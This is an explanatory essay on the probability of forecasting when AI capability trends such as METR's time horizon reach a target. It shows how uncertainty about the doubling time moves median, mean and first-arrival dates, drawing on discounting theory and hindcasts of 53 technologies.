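# How uncertainty about an exponential growth rate changes the median date of reaching an AI capability target

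## From a growth rate to an arrival date

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. Some measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do have grown this way for years. To predict when AI will reach a chosen level of capability, forecasters extend the trend and find the date when it crosses that level. The date depends on the growth rate, which nobody knows exactly because forecasters estimate it from a limited number of measurements and because it may change. A careful forecast therefore gives a range of dates, and people often quote the median, the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that AI has reached the target. Elementary probability is enough to work out how uncertainty about the rate changes the median, and the answer depends on how the forecaster expresses that uncertainty.

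Many AI forecasts of this kind extrapolate a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures how difficult the task is, not how long an AI can work alone. AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

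### The formula for the arrival time

Ximera, an online calculus text from Ohio State University, defines exponential growth as growth in proportion to the size already reached. The function with that property is

x(t) = x₀ · exp(gt)

where x₀ is today's level, t is the time from now in years, and exp(gt) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power gt. The growth rate g is the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of x. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the curve becomes a straight line and g is its slope.

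Now fix a target X and look for the arrival time T at which x reaches it. Setting X = x₀ · exp(gT), dividing both sides by x₀ and taking natural logarithms gives ln(X/x₀) = gT. Write L for ln(X/x₀), the distance still to cover on the logarithmic scale. Then

T = L/g

Most people find doublings easier to picture than natural logarithms. The doubling time D is the time in which x doubles, so gD = ln 2 and D = ln 2/g, or roughly 0.693 divided by g. It depends on g alone. A quantity that takes six months to go from 1 to 2 also takes six months to go from 500 to 1,000. The number of doublings remaining, n, is the base-2 logarithm of X/x₀, which equals L/ln 2. Substituting both into the formula gives the same arrival time in another form:

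T = n · D

Suppose the best AI model today has a time horizon of one hour and the target is 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time human work. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the target is 10 doublings away. If each doubling takes 6 months, the model will reach the target in 60 months. The other form of the formula gives the same result, since g is 0.693/0.5 = 1.386 per year, L is ln 1,024 = 6.931, and 6.931/1.386 is 5 years.

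The example also shows that an error in the doubling time matters more the further away the target is. If the doubling time is really 7 months instead of 6, each of the ten doublings takes a month longer and the target arrives 10 months late. If today's level is wrong by a factor of two, the arrival time changes by one doubling, or 6 months, however distant the target is. Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they argue that their long-range conclusion would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10. A factor of 10 is about 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years at their estimate of seven months per doubling. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, counted the slope of the long-run trend among the most important numbers to estimate, ahead of the exact time horizon of any particular model.

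### Median, mean and percentile

If the forecaster assigns probabilities to several values of D, the formula gives a probability distribution over T. The 10th percentile is the date by which the chance of arrival is 10%, the 50th percentile, or median, is the date by which it is 50%, and the 90th is the date by which it is 90%. The mean is the average of all the arrival times, weighted by their probabilities, so unlike the median it depends on how late the late arrivals are.

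If five arrival times of 40, 50, 60, 80 and 170 months are equally likely, the median is 60 months and the mean is 80. If the last figure is 1,700 instead of 170, the median stays at 60 but the mean rises to 386 months. A distribution with a longer tail on one side is skewed, and the longer tail pulls the mean towards it.

NIST, the US standards institute, illustrates the gap between the mean and the median with 10,000 random numbers from each of several distributions. Its sample from the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, has a mean of 0.005 and a median of −0.010, which are equal for practical purposes. Its sample from the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric about zero but has extremely heavy tails, has a median of −0.016 and a mean of 3.70. Collecting more data would not have improved that mean. NIST recommends the median for data with extreme values in the tails, but for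 ordinary skewed data it finds neither measure clearly better. The choice depends on the use. Someone who loses a fixed amount for each month of waiting should use the mean, while someone betting on whether the target will be reached before or after a given year needs the median.

### The lognormal distribution

Growth rates and doubling times in these forecasts are positive numbers, and doubts about them tend to be proportional: a forecaster is more likely to think "right to within a factor of two" than "right to within three months". The lognormal distribution suits both features. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Two numbers describe it, the median m and the log spread s, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. About two thirds of the probability lies between m divided by exp(s) and m multiplied by exp(s). The range is symmetric in ratios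 and lopsided in months, with a long upper tail. That tail lifts the mean above the median, to

mean = m · exp(s²/2)

With m = 1 and s = 1, the formula gives a mean of 1.649. NIST's lognormal sample is close, with a median of 0.989 and a mean of 1.677.

For a lognormal doubling time with a median of 6 months and a log spread of 0.5, two thirds of the probability lies between 3.6 and 9.9 months. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 3.2 and 11.4 months, and the mean is 6.8 months. Multiplying a lognormal quantity by a constant leaves it lognormal with the same log spread, so if D is lognormal, T = n · D is too. The reciprocal of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal with the same log spread, so a forecaster who gives the growth rate a lognormal distribution has given the doubling time one as well.

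### Jensen's inequality and the two forms of the formula

Averaging the inputs before a calculation can give a different answer from averaging its outputs. For example, the average of 2 and 4 is 3, whose square is 9, but the average of their squares, 4 and 16, is 10. This happens because the curve of squares bends upward, so a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. Jensen's inequality states that for any curve that bends upward, the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average input. The inequality reverses for a curve that bends downward, and the two sides are equal for a straight line.

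Biologists know the result as the fallacy of the average. *Performance in a variable world* gives the example of an organism that spends 12 hours a day at 21°C and 12 hours at 31°C. Its average temperature is 26°C, but it performs worse on average than it would at a steady 26°C, because the curve relating performance to temperature bends downward over that range.

The two forms of the arrival-time formula differ in exactly this respect. With 10 doublings remaining, the arrival times are:

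| Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time D (months) | Arrival time T (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 12 | 120 |
| 1.39 | 6 | 60 |
| 2.08 | 4 | 40 |
| 2.77 | 3 | 30 |

In the first column, g rises by the same amount at each step. The first step brings the target 60 months closer, the second 20 months and the third only 10. Plotted against g, the arrival time therefore falls steeply and then flattens out. This curve bends upward at every positive rate, because the second derivative of L/g is 2L/g³, which is positive whenever L and g are. Plotted against D, the arrival time n · D is a straight line through the origin, and every extra month of doubling time adds 10 months, whether D goes from 3 to 4 or from 11 to 12.

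For a single known trend, the growth rate and the doubling time carry the same information, but averaging over growth rates is not the same as averaging over doubling times. If one forecaster gives a growth rate of "1.39 per year, give or take" and another gives a doubling time of "6 months, give or take", they share a central trend but may be describing different distributions of dates.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

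So far, only the growth rate has been uncertain. Real forecasts can go wrong in more ways, three of which are worth distinguishing.

The first is parameter uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about the growth rate g. The curve is exponential and g has one true value, but the forecaster has only an estimate of it. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. Ten doublings would take about 4.5 years at the short end of that interval and about 6.6 years at the long end.

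Noise is random movement around the trend, and it would remain even if we knew the true growth rate. Suppose that each year the logarithm of capability rises by g plus an independent random shock. Uncertainty grows as the shocks accumulate, but they partly cancel, so after nine years their combined standard deviation is only three times that of a single year. An error in g repeats every year, so its effect after nine years is nine times its effect after one year. Measurement error also makes the starting point uncertain. In the January 2026 note, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The true starting point could therefore be about 1.4 doublings below the estimate or 2.1 above it, which at 6 months per doubling would put the target about 8 months later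 or 12 months earlier.

The last kind concerns the shape of the curve. Growth might be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, or logistic, starting like an exponential and later leveling off. METR reports that an exponential fits the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. It also considers a logistic curve a poor fit, since it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, and small differences in early data can imply very different ceilings, so a good fit to past data doesn't determine the later shape. Kwa and colleagues expect that training models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it. They attribute most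 of their uncertainty about dates to such changes and to doubts about whether results on their test tasks carry over to real work, but the ranges in their plot of possible dates include neither of these sources of uncertainty.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a disagreement is about the growth rate or the shape of the curve. When METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks, it found a doubling time of 196.5 days over the full series and 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. Ten doublings take 5.4 years at the slower pace and 3.6 years at the faster. The two figures could be rival estimates of a single constant rate, or growth could have sped up, in which case there is no constant rate to estimate.

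Forecasters in other fields have learned that leaving out some of these sources of uncertainty makes a forecast look too certain. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman reports that when a common family of time-series models was tested, intervals that should have contained 95% of later outcomes contained between 71% and 87%. He lists four sources because he separates choosing the wrong model for past data from a change in the process in the future. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, draws on work by the econometricians Clements and Hendry, who found that structural shifts and misspecified models produce the most persistent errors in macroeconomic forecasts. The paper nevertheless covers only errors in parameter estimates, because it is virtually impossible to determine how far a structure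 is changing in the middle of the change, and an analyst who assumes a particular change has little evidence for it.

For the same reason, the unknown rate is a sensible place to start with AI forecasts, even if the shape of the curve matters more in the end. Suppose a forecaster is sure that growth is exponential at a constant rate. She counts 10 doublings remaining at 6 months each, so she quotes a date 60 months away. She then concedes that 6 months was only her best guess and that the true doubling time could be well above or below it. Her range of dates has to widen, since the target could arrive earlier or later than she thought. It is less obvious which way the single date she quotes should move, if at all.

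## An unknown constant rate: when uncertainty makes the date earlier, later or leaves it alone

The forecaster with 10 doublings remaining can find out how her date should change by replacing her best guess of a 6-month doubling time with a probability distribution. Suppose she knows exactly how far away the target is. Then the only unknown is the doubling time D, or equivalently the growth rate g, and each possible value gives one arrival time.

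### The median date depends only on the median rate

Suppose she thinks the true doubling time is as likely to be above 6 months as below it. If it is below 6 months, ten doublings take less than 60 months, and if it is above, they take more. The chance of arrival by month 60 is therefore 50%, so 60 months is the median, however far above or below 6 months the doubling time might be. In symbols,

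median T = n · median D = L / median g

The second equality holds because a shorter doubling time means a higher growth rate, so the median doubling time corresponds to the median growth rate. Other percentiles work the same way, except that the order reverses for growth rates. The 10th percentile of the arrival time is ten times the 10th percentile of the doubling time, which corresponds to the 90th percentile of the growth rate.

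The five equally likely arrival times from the earlier example of the mean and median (40, 50, 60, 80 and 170 months) correspond to doubling times of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 17 months. If we spread the doubling times out to 2, 3, 6, 15 and 60 months, the median arrival time is still 60 months.

More uncertainty about the growth rate therefore moves the median date only if it moves the median rate, which it often doesn't. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of capability gives an estimate of g with roughly symmetric error. If that estimate is 1.39 per year, 1.39 is both the mean and the median of the forecaster's distribution, and widening the error bars equally on both sides leaves the median date at 60 months. The same is true of a doubling time of "6 months, give or take 2" if she means the range to be symmetric in months. The median date shifts when the distribution is skewed and she widens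 it while holding something other than its median fixed.

### The mean date and the slow cases

The mean behaves differently. Writing E[·] for the probability-weighted average, the mean arrival time is

mean T = L · E[1/g] ≥ L / E[g]

If the forecaster adds spread to the growth rate g but keeps its mean fixed, the mean date can only get later. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the curve 1/g bends upward.

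For example, suppose the growth rate is either 0.69 or 2.08 per year, with equal odds. The average rate is 1.39, which corresponds to a 6-month doubling time, but the arrival times are 120 and 40 months, which average 80. Compared with the original 60 months, the slow case arrives 60 months later and the fast case only 20 months earlier. For small spreads, the mean arrival time increases by a fraction approximately equal to the square of the ratio of the rate's standard deviation to its mean. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, the mean arrival time is about 4% longer, or a little over two months in this example.

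The delay is much larger if growth might be very slow. Let the growth rate be equally likely to take any value in a range centred on 1.39 per year. The median date is 60 months whatever the width of the range, but the mean date depends heavily on the lower end:

| Lowest possible rate, as a share of the central rate | Median date (months) | Mean date (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 66 |
| 10% | 60 | 98 |
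| 1% | 60 | 160 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 228 |
| 0 | 60 | infinite |

Near the bottom of the table, each tenfold cut in the lowest rate adds about 69 months to the mean. These additions never shrink, so the mean grows without limit as the lowest rate approaches zero. The same happens for any distribution with positive density at zero, meaning that the chance of a rate between zero and some tiny value shrinks only in proportion to that value. Halving the rate doubles the wait, and the probability of such slow rates doesn't fall fast enough to offset the longer waits.

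Forecasters can get an infinite mean arrival time without noticing. Suppose a fitted trend gives g a normal distribution with a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.3 per year. Zero is more than four and a half standard deviations below the mean, but the density there is still positive, so the mean arrival time is infinite. A simulation with 10,000 draws would almost certainly miss this and give a mean of about 63 months. The normal distribution also gives a chance of about two in a million that the rate is negative, in which case the target is never reached. The formula L/g turns a negative rate into a negative arrival time, so a program that doesn't check for negative rates would average in dates in the past. None of this affects the median, which stays finite as long as the chance of never reaching the target is below 50%.

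A lognormal growth rate avoids the problem, because its density falls to zero so fast near zero that the mean of 1/g is finite.

### One lognormal spread, three different answers

Suppose the forecaster now gives the doubling time a lognormal distribution with a log spread of 0.5. She still has to decide where to centre it. She could keep 6 months as the median doubling time, keep it as the mean doubling time, or keep the mean growth rate at 1.39 per year. These three choices were equivalent when she was certain of the rate.

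With this log spread, the mean of a lognormal quantity is 1.133 times its median. If she keeps the mean doubling time at 6 months, the median must be 6/1.133, or 5.3 months. The median date falls to 53 months and the mean date stays at 60.

If she keeps the mean growth rate, the same factor makes the median date later instead of earlier. The rate is also lognormal, with the same log spread, so its median is 1.39/1.133, or 1.22 per year. That gives a median doubling time of 6.8 months and a median date of 68 months. The mean date is 1.133 times the median date, or 77 months.

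If she keeps the median doubling time, the median date is 60 months and the mean date is 68.

| What she keeps fixed | 10% date | Median date | Mean date | 90% date | Chance of arrival by month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean doubling time | 28 | 53 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Median doubling time | 32 | 60 | 68 | 114 | 50% |
| Mean growth rate | 36 | 68 | 77 | 129 | 40% |

The dates are in months. All three forecasts have the same log spread, and she could describe each as "6 months, with some uncertainty". Yet the median dates at the two extremes are 15 months apart. The gap grows quickly with the spread. The median dates would be only 4 months apart (58 and 62) with a log spread of 0.25, but 63 months apart (36 and 99) with a log spread of 1.

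There is no mathematical rule for which quantity to keep fixed, so the choice should depend on how she arrived at the 6 months. If she averaged several published doubling times, she has a mean doubling time; if she averaged the slopes of several fitted trends, she has a mean growth rate; and if she picked the value that the truth was equally likely to fall above or below, she has a median. In the discussion under *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay on what METR's trend implies for AI forecasts, readers compared a long-run doubling time of 7 months with a more recent one of about 4 months. Averaging these doubling times with equal weight gives 5.5 months, so ten doublings would take 55 months. Averaging the growth rates instead gives a doubling time of 5.1 months, so ten doublings would take 51 months.

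It would be safer for a forecaster to write down her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the doubling time than to start from a single number and widen it. Her 50th percentile fixes the centre of the distribution, and the median date follows from it.

Real forecasts are often much wider than the example. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, or from about 1 year away to more than 25. A lognormal distribution with its 10th and 90th percentiles at 1 and 25 years has a log spread of about 1.26 and a mean 2.2 times its median. The comparison is loose because Kokotajlo's range reflects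 uncertainty about far more than the growth rate, but with a spread of that size, the difference between keeping a mean and keeping a median matters in practice. *Broad Timelines* gives its own median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and argues that no single number sums up distributions of this shape.

### When average capability reaches the target

In one calculation, uncertainty does bring the date forward through Jensen's inequality. The forecaster averages capability over all the possible growth rates and finds when that average reaches the target, instead of finding an arrival time for each rate.

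Let the doubling time be 4 or 8 months with equal odds. The arrival times are 40 and 80 months, so the mean is 60. Starting from a time horizon of one hour, the average capability after t months is

½ · 2^(t/4) + ½ · 2^(t/8)

To find when this equals 1,024 hours, let u = 2^(t/8). Since 2^(t/4) is u², the equation becomes u² + u = 2,048, so u = 44.8 and t = 43.9 months. The average capability reaches the target 16 months before the mean arrival time.

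At month 43.9, the fast case has a time horizon of about 2,003 hours, nearly twice the target, which it passed at month 40. The slow case has a time horizon of about 45 hours and will take another three years to reach the target. Their average is 1,024 hours, which is far from both cases, and 98% of it comes from the fast case.

Because exp(gt) is a convex function of g, its average is at least exp(E[g]t). The average capability therefore reaches the target no later than L/E[g], the date that the mean growth rate gives. In the example, the mean rate is 1.56 per year, a doubling time of 5.3 months, so L/E[g] is 53.3 months. Of the 16 months between 60 and 43.9, nearly 7 come from averaging rates instead of doubling times, and the rest come from averaging capabilities.

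The fastest case dominates because exponential growth multiplies its lead again and again, while its probability counts only once. If the fastest case has probability p and doubling time D_f, its contribution to the average is p · 2^(t/D_f). That contribution alone reaches the target at

D_f · (n + log₂(1/p))

Halving the probability of the fastest case therefore delays this date by only one of that case's doubling times. With a doubling time of 4 months, the formula gives 44 months for a probability of 1/2, 53 months for 1/10 and 67 months for 1/100.

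The two-case example has no single median date, because the chance of arrival is exactly 50% from month 40 to month 80. Suppose instead that the doubling time has a 10% chance of being 4 months and a 90% chance of being 8 months. The median date is then month 80, but the average capability reaches the target at month 52.8, when the chance that AI has reached it is only 10%. Anyone who reported month 52.8 as the expected date of arrival would be giving a date that is 90% likely to be too early under this forecast.

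Averaging capability across the possible growth rates also makes growth look superexponential, even though it is exactly exponential in each case. The average capability grows at a weighted average of the possible rates, and the weights shift towards the faster rates over time. In the example with equal odds, the average starts out doubling every 5.3 months and is doubling about every 4 months by month 43.9, so it curves upward on a logarithmic chart.

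With a lognormal growth rate, the average capability is infinite at every moment after the start. If the median doubling time is 6 months and the log spread is 0.5, the chance that the growth rate is at least 100 times its median is about 2 in 10²⁰. But at 100 times the median rate, capability doubles 100 times in six months, which multiplies it by about 10³⁰. Multiplying the probability by this factor gives about 20 billion, so growth rates this high add at least 20 billion hours to the average time horizon after six months. Still higher rates add more, without limit, because the tail of a lognormal distribution falls more slowly than exp(gt) rises. A simulation would still give a finite average, but it would depend on the fastest few draws and tend to grow with the number of draws.

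Expected capability is infinite because the forecast assigns some probability to every growth rate, however implausible, and the expectation weights each rate by the capability it would produce. We can't infer anything about AI from this infinity. The same forecast has a finite median arrival time of 60 months.

### The same problem with interest rates

Economists faced a version of this problem when they asked how much a benefit in the distant future is worth today. At an interest rate r, a dollar received in t years is worth exp(−rt) dollars now. Over centuries, this discount factor is extremely sensitive to r.

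Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that when future interest rates are uncertain, we should average the discount factors over the possible scenarios instead of averaging the rates. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 5%, with equal odds. A dollar in 200 years is then worth 13.5 cents today at 1% and less than a hundredth of a cent at 5%. The average is 6.8 cents, equivalent to a single rate of about 1.35%. Using the average rate of 3% would give a quarter of a cent.

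The low-rate scenario supplies almost all of the average value, and its share grows with the distance into the future. Weitzman proved that the effective rate starts at the average of the possible rates and falls towards the lowest of them. When each scenario has a constant rate, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates, with each scenario weighted by its current contribution to the average. The same mathematics applies to average capability with the sign reversed, so the effective growth rate rises towards the highest possible rate at a speed equal to the corresponding weighted variance.

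The reversed version also appears in economics. *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) compares the two procedures for someone who must decide on an investment before learning the interest rate. She can convert the future benefit into today's money by averaging exp(−rt), or convert today's cost into future money by averaging exp(rt). Both look reasonable, but the effective rate falls to the lowest possible value with the first and rises to the highest with the second, so they could lead to opposite decisions about the same project.

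The two procedures give the same effective rate if each scenario is weighted by how much an extra dollar would matter to people in it, as well as by its probability. That rate declines over time towards the lowest possible one. Weitzman's original formula is exactly right under a logarithmic utility function, a common way of modelling how people value consumption.

The economists had to reconcile their two answers because there was only one decision to make. A forecaster doesn't have to reconcile the mean date, the median date and the average-capability date, because they are answers to different questions. The average-capability date would matter to someone whose gains were proportional to measured capability, so that a 2,003-hour time horizon was worth about 45 times as much to her as a 45-hour one. Even she would care more about the average capability at each date than about when that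 average reached a particular level. The average-capability date is the wrong calculation for anyone asking when AI is likely to reach the target.

### The first of several developers

Suppose three developers, rather than one, are each 10 doublings from the target. Each has its own doubling time, with a median of 6 months and a log spread of 0.5, so each developer's median arrival is 60 months away. If the three doubling times are independent, the first arrival tends to come well before 60 months, because it depends only on the fastest developer.

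The median time of the first arrival is the month by which there is a 50% chance that none of the three developers has reached the target. Since 0.79 cubed is about a half, each developer must then have about a 79% chance of not having reached it, and so about a 21% chance of having done so. The 21st percentile of the lognormal arrival time is 40 months, so that is the median. With two developers it would be 46 months, and with ten it would be 28.

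Here more spread makes the median date of the first arrival earlier, even though each developer's own median stays at 60 months. With a log spread of 0.25, the median for the first of three developers is 49 months instead of 40. With no spread, all three arrive at month 60.

This result depends heavily on the developers' doubling times being independent. AI developers use similar chips and methods and learn from each other's published work, so a general slowdown would probably affect them all. If their doubling times were identical, the number of developers would make no difference and the median would be 60 months. If half of the variance in the logarithm of the doubling time were common to all three developers and half were specific to each, the median for the first arrival would be about 45 months.

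METR's trend follows the most capable models available at each date, whichever company made them, so it already includes the advantage of having several competitors. A forecaster who applies that trend to each of three developers and then takes the earliest of the three dates counts that advantage twice. Taking the earliest date is appropriate when the doubling times describe individual developers.

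### A doubling time redrawn at each doubling

Now suppose there is a single developer again, but the doubling time varies. Each of the ten doublings has its own length, drawn independently from the same lognormal distribution with a median of 6 months and a log spread of 0.5. The arrival time is now the sum of ten draws, whereas before it was one draw multiplied by ten.

The mean date is 68 months in both versions, because each doubling takes 6.8 months on average, but the median date moves from 60 months to about 67. Over ten draws, slow and fast doublings partly offset each other, so the total is usually close to ten times the mean. It usually comes out above 60 because a slow doubling can take much more than 6 months, while a fast one can save at most 6.

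The range of dates also narrows. The 10% and 90% dates were 32 and 114 months with one unknown doubling time, but they are roughly 54 and 83 months with ten independent draws, because short and long doubling times partly cancel out.

The later median depends on redrawing the growth rate at each doubling. If the rate instead changes every month, with the same distribution, progress adds up month by month on the logarithmic scale, so the median date depends on the average growth rate. The mean of the lognormal rate is 1.133 times its median, and the median date falls to about 53 months. Slow rates no longer last longer than fast ones, as they did when each rate applied to a whole doubling, and a very fast month can include several doublings. A forecaster who says only that the pace "varies" therefore hasn't specified enough to show whether her median should be earlier or later than 60 months.

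How long a change of pace lasts also matters in the discounting literature. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper from the research organisation Resources for the Future, examined two centuries of US interest rates. It found that uncertainty lowers the appropriate rate for the distant future when the rate's movements are persistent, that is, highly correlated over time. Weitzman gives a reason to expect some persistence. Even if interest rates fluctuate around a long-run average, that average is itself uncertain, and an error in it does not average out over time. Similarly, individual AI doublings may well vary in length, but the forecaster also doesn't know the typical length, and that uncertainty affects every doubling. The most realistic version of the example would combine both kinds of uncertainty, giving a median between 60 and 67 months if the redrawing happens at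 each doubling and the total spread per doubling stays at 0.5.

### Do wider error bars mean earlier AI?

The table shows how uncertainty changes a forecast that would be 60 months without it. For entries marked lognormal, the direction of the change depends on that distribution's long upper tail and could differ for another shape.

| What stays fixed as the spread grows | Date reported | Direction | Worked example (months) |
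|---|---|---|---|
| Median doubling time or median rate | Median | Unchanged | 60 |
| Median doubling time, lognormal | Mean | Later | 68 |
| Median doubling time, lognormal | 10% date | Earlier | 32 |
| Mean doubling time, lognormal | Median | Earlier | 53 |
| Mean doubling time | Mean | Unchanged | 60 |
| Mean growth rate, lognormal | Median | Later | 68 |
| Mean growth rate | Mean | Later | 77 |
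| Mean doubling time | Average capability reaches the target | Earlier | 43.9, for 4 or 8 months |
| Median doubling time of each of three independent developers | Median for the first arrival | Earlier | 40 |
| Median doubling time, lognormal, redrawn at each doubling | Median | Later | 67 |

Greater uncertainty about the doubling time doesn't move the median date if the forecaster keeps the median doubling time fixed, which is the natural reading of "about 6 months, but I'm not sure". It makes the median date earlier if she keeps the mean of a lognormal doubling time fixed, or if she is waiting for the first of several independent developers. People who follow AI forecasts sometimes say that wider error bars mean earlier AI, but this isn't true of the median date in general.

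More spread around a fixed median does, however, raise the chance of arrival by an earlier date. In the discussion under *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, one commenter said that in his own model a 4-month doubling time usually put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, after 2027. He added that putting error bars around the 4 months "increases the chance of AGI soon", and he was asking about a date before his median. In the 60-month example, a log spread of 0.5 raises the chance of arrival within three years from zero to 15%.

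The same spread also raises, from zero to 17%, the chance that AI still hasn't reached the target after eight years. Wider error bars make arrival by any date after the median less likely. For example, the chance of arrival within six years falls from 100%, when the forecaster was sure of her 6 months, to 64%.

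## Forecast errors for 53 technologies

The forecaster in the example picked her log spread of 0.5 without any evidence. Records of older technologies show how large the errors of exponential forecasts have been. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used yearly costs for 53 technologies, from milk to DNA sequencing, to make thousands of forecasts, each based only on the data available at the time. Its model includes both noise and an unknown growth rate, so it shows how much each contributes to the error.

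The forecasts for the 53 technologies concern falling costs, but the same mathematics applies to rising capabilities. If the cost of a transistor falls tenfold, a dollar buys ten times as many transistors.

### A random walk with drift

Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Farmer and Lafond assume that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

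The constant drift μ is the growth rate g with its sign reversed. The shocks n_t are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation K.

Forecasters have more often fitted a straight line to the logarithms of cost and treated each year's deviation from it as temporary. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year the cost keeps falling from its new, lower level, with no tendency to return to the old line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially a few years ahead.

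To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest cost and add τ times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. Writing μ̂ for that estimate,

forecast error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The next τ shocks have a combined variance of K²τ. The estimate μ̂ averages m changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

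variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With a rate estimated from five yearly changes, the two parts grow as follows, in units of K²:

| Years ahead (τ) | From noise | From error in the rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two parts of the variance are equal when τ equals m. When τ is larger, the error in the rate contributes more, and by year 20 it accounts for 80% of the variance. A longer record reduces only the error in the rate.

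The forecaster doesn't know K either and has to estimate it from the same m changes. If those changes happen to vary less than usual, her estimate is too low and her error bars are too narrow. Dividing each forecast error by the estimated K and by √(τ + τ²/m) therefore gives a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. For m = 5, a 95% interval has to extend 2.78 estimated standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96, and the average square of these scaled errors is twice what it would be if K were known.

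The Student t distribution is the same for every technology and every horizon, so Farmer and Lafond could pool their results. A single record of 15 or 20 years is too short to test a forecasting method, but 53 together are enough.

### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. For each technology, they picked a past year, estimated the drift and noise from the five changes before it, and forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved forward a year and repeated this. The procedure, called hindcasting, produced 6,391 forecasts.

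The squared errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond tested whether the difference could be explained by autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In their extended model, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change, which multiplies the variance at long horizons by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63 this factor is 1.9, and the predicted errors match the observed ones at nearly all horizons.

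That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose θ = 0.63 to produce it. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, the average was about 0.25, and statistical tests rejected a model with that value. The higher value may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as growth rates that change over time. Still, adjusting this one number made the predictions match the data at 20 different horizons, which was not guaranteed.

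Other results suggest that the trends were fairly stable. Using more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, reduced the errors by about as much as expected if each technology's drift is constant. Some of the records contain clear breaks in trend, and the errors already include their effect. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes the opposite bias in a 2021 comparison of six energy technologies, where both expert judgement and statistical models predicted that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

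The solar panel forecast can be checked against later prices. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15 a year from 33 yearly changes. Starting from the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt, these estimates imply a median forecast of 30 cents for 2023, with about two thirds of the probability between 15 and 62 cents. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost of 26 cents for 2023, in 2020 dollars. This is close to the median, although it would have been hard for the cost to fall outside such a wide range.

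The noise, K, was also larger for technologies that improved faster. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, a linear fit that explained 87% of the variation in K. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

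### Does knowing future production help?

Engineers often forecast costs from cumulative production instead of time. Under Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft production, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the hindcasts with this rule for 51 of the technologies. They supplied the true future production figures, a considerable advantage, but the rule's forecasts were only slightly better than those of a simple trend over time.

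Moore's law and Wright's law give similar forecasts because cumulative production grew almost exponentially. If production grows at a constant rate, it goes through the same number of doublings each year, so cost falls by the same percentage each year. The two methods are then identical, with the same error variance, K²(τ + τ²/m). A forecaster could tell them apart only if production sped up or slowed down sharply, which rarely happened in these records. Baumgärtner and Farmer still describe the choice between them as an open question.

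### Why they forecast the median cost

Under the random walk, the logarithm of the future cost is normally distributed if K is known, so the cost itself is lognormal. The median cost is today's cost times exp(μ̂τ), and the mean is larger:

mean cost = median cost · exp(½K²(τ + τ²/m))

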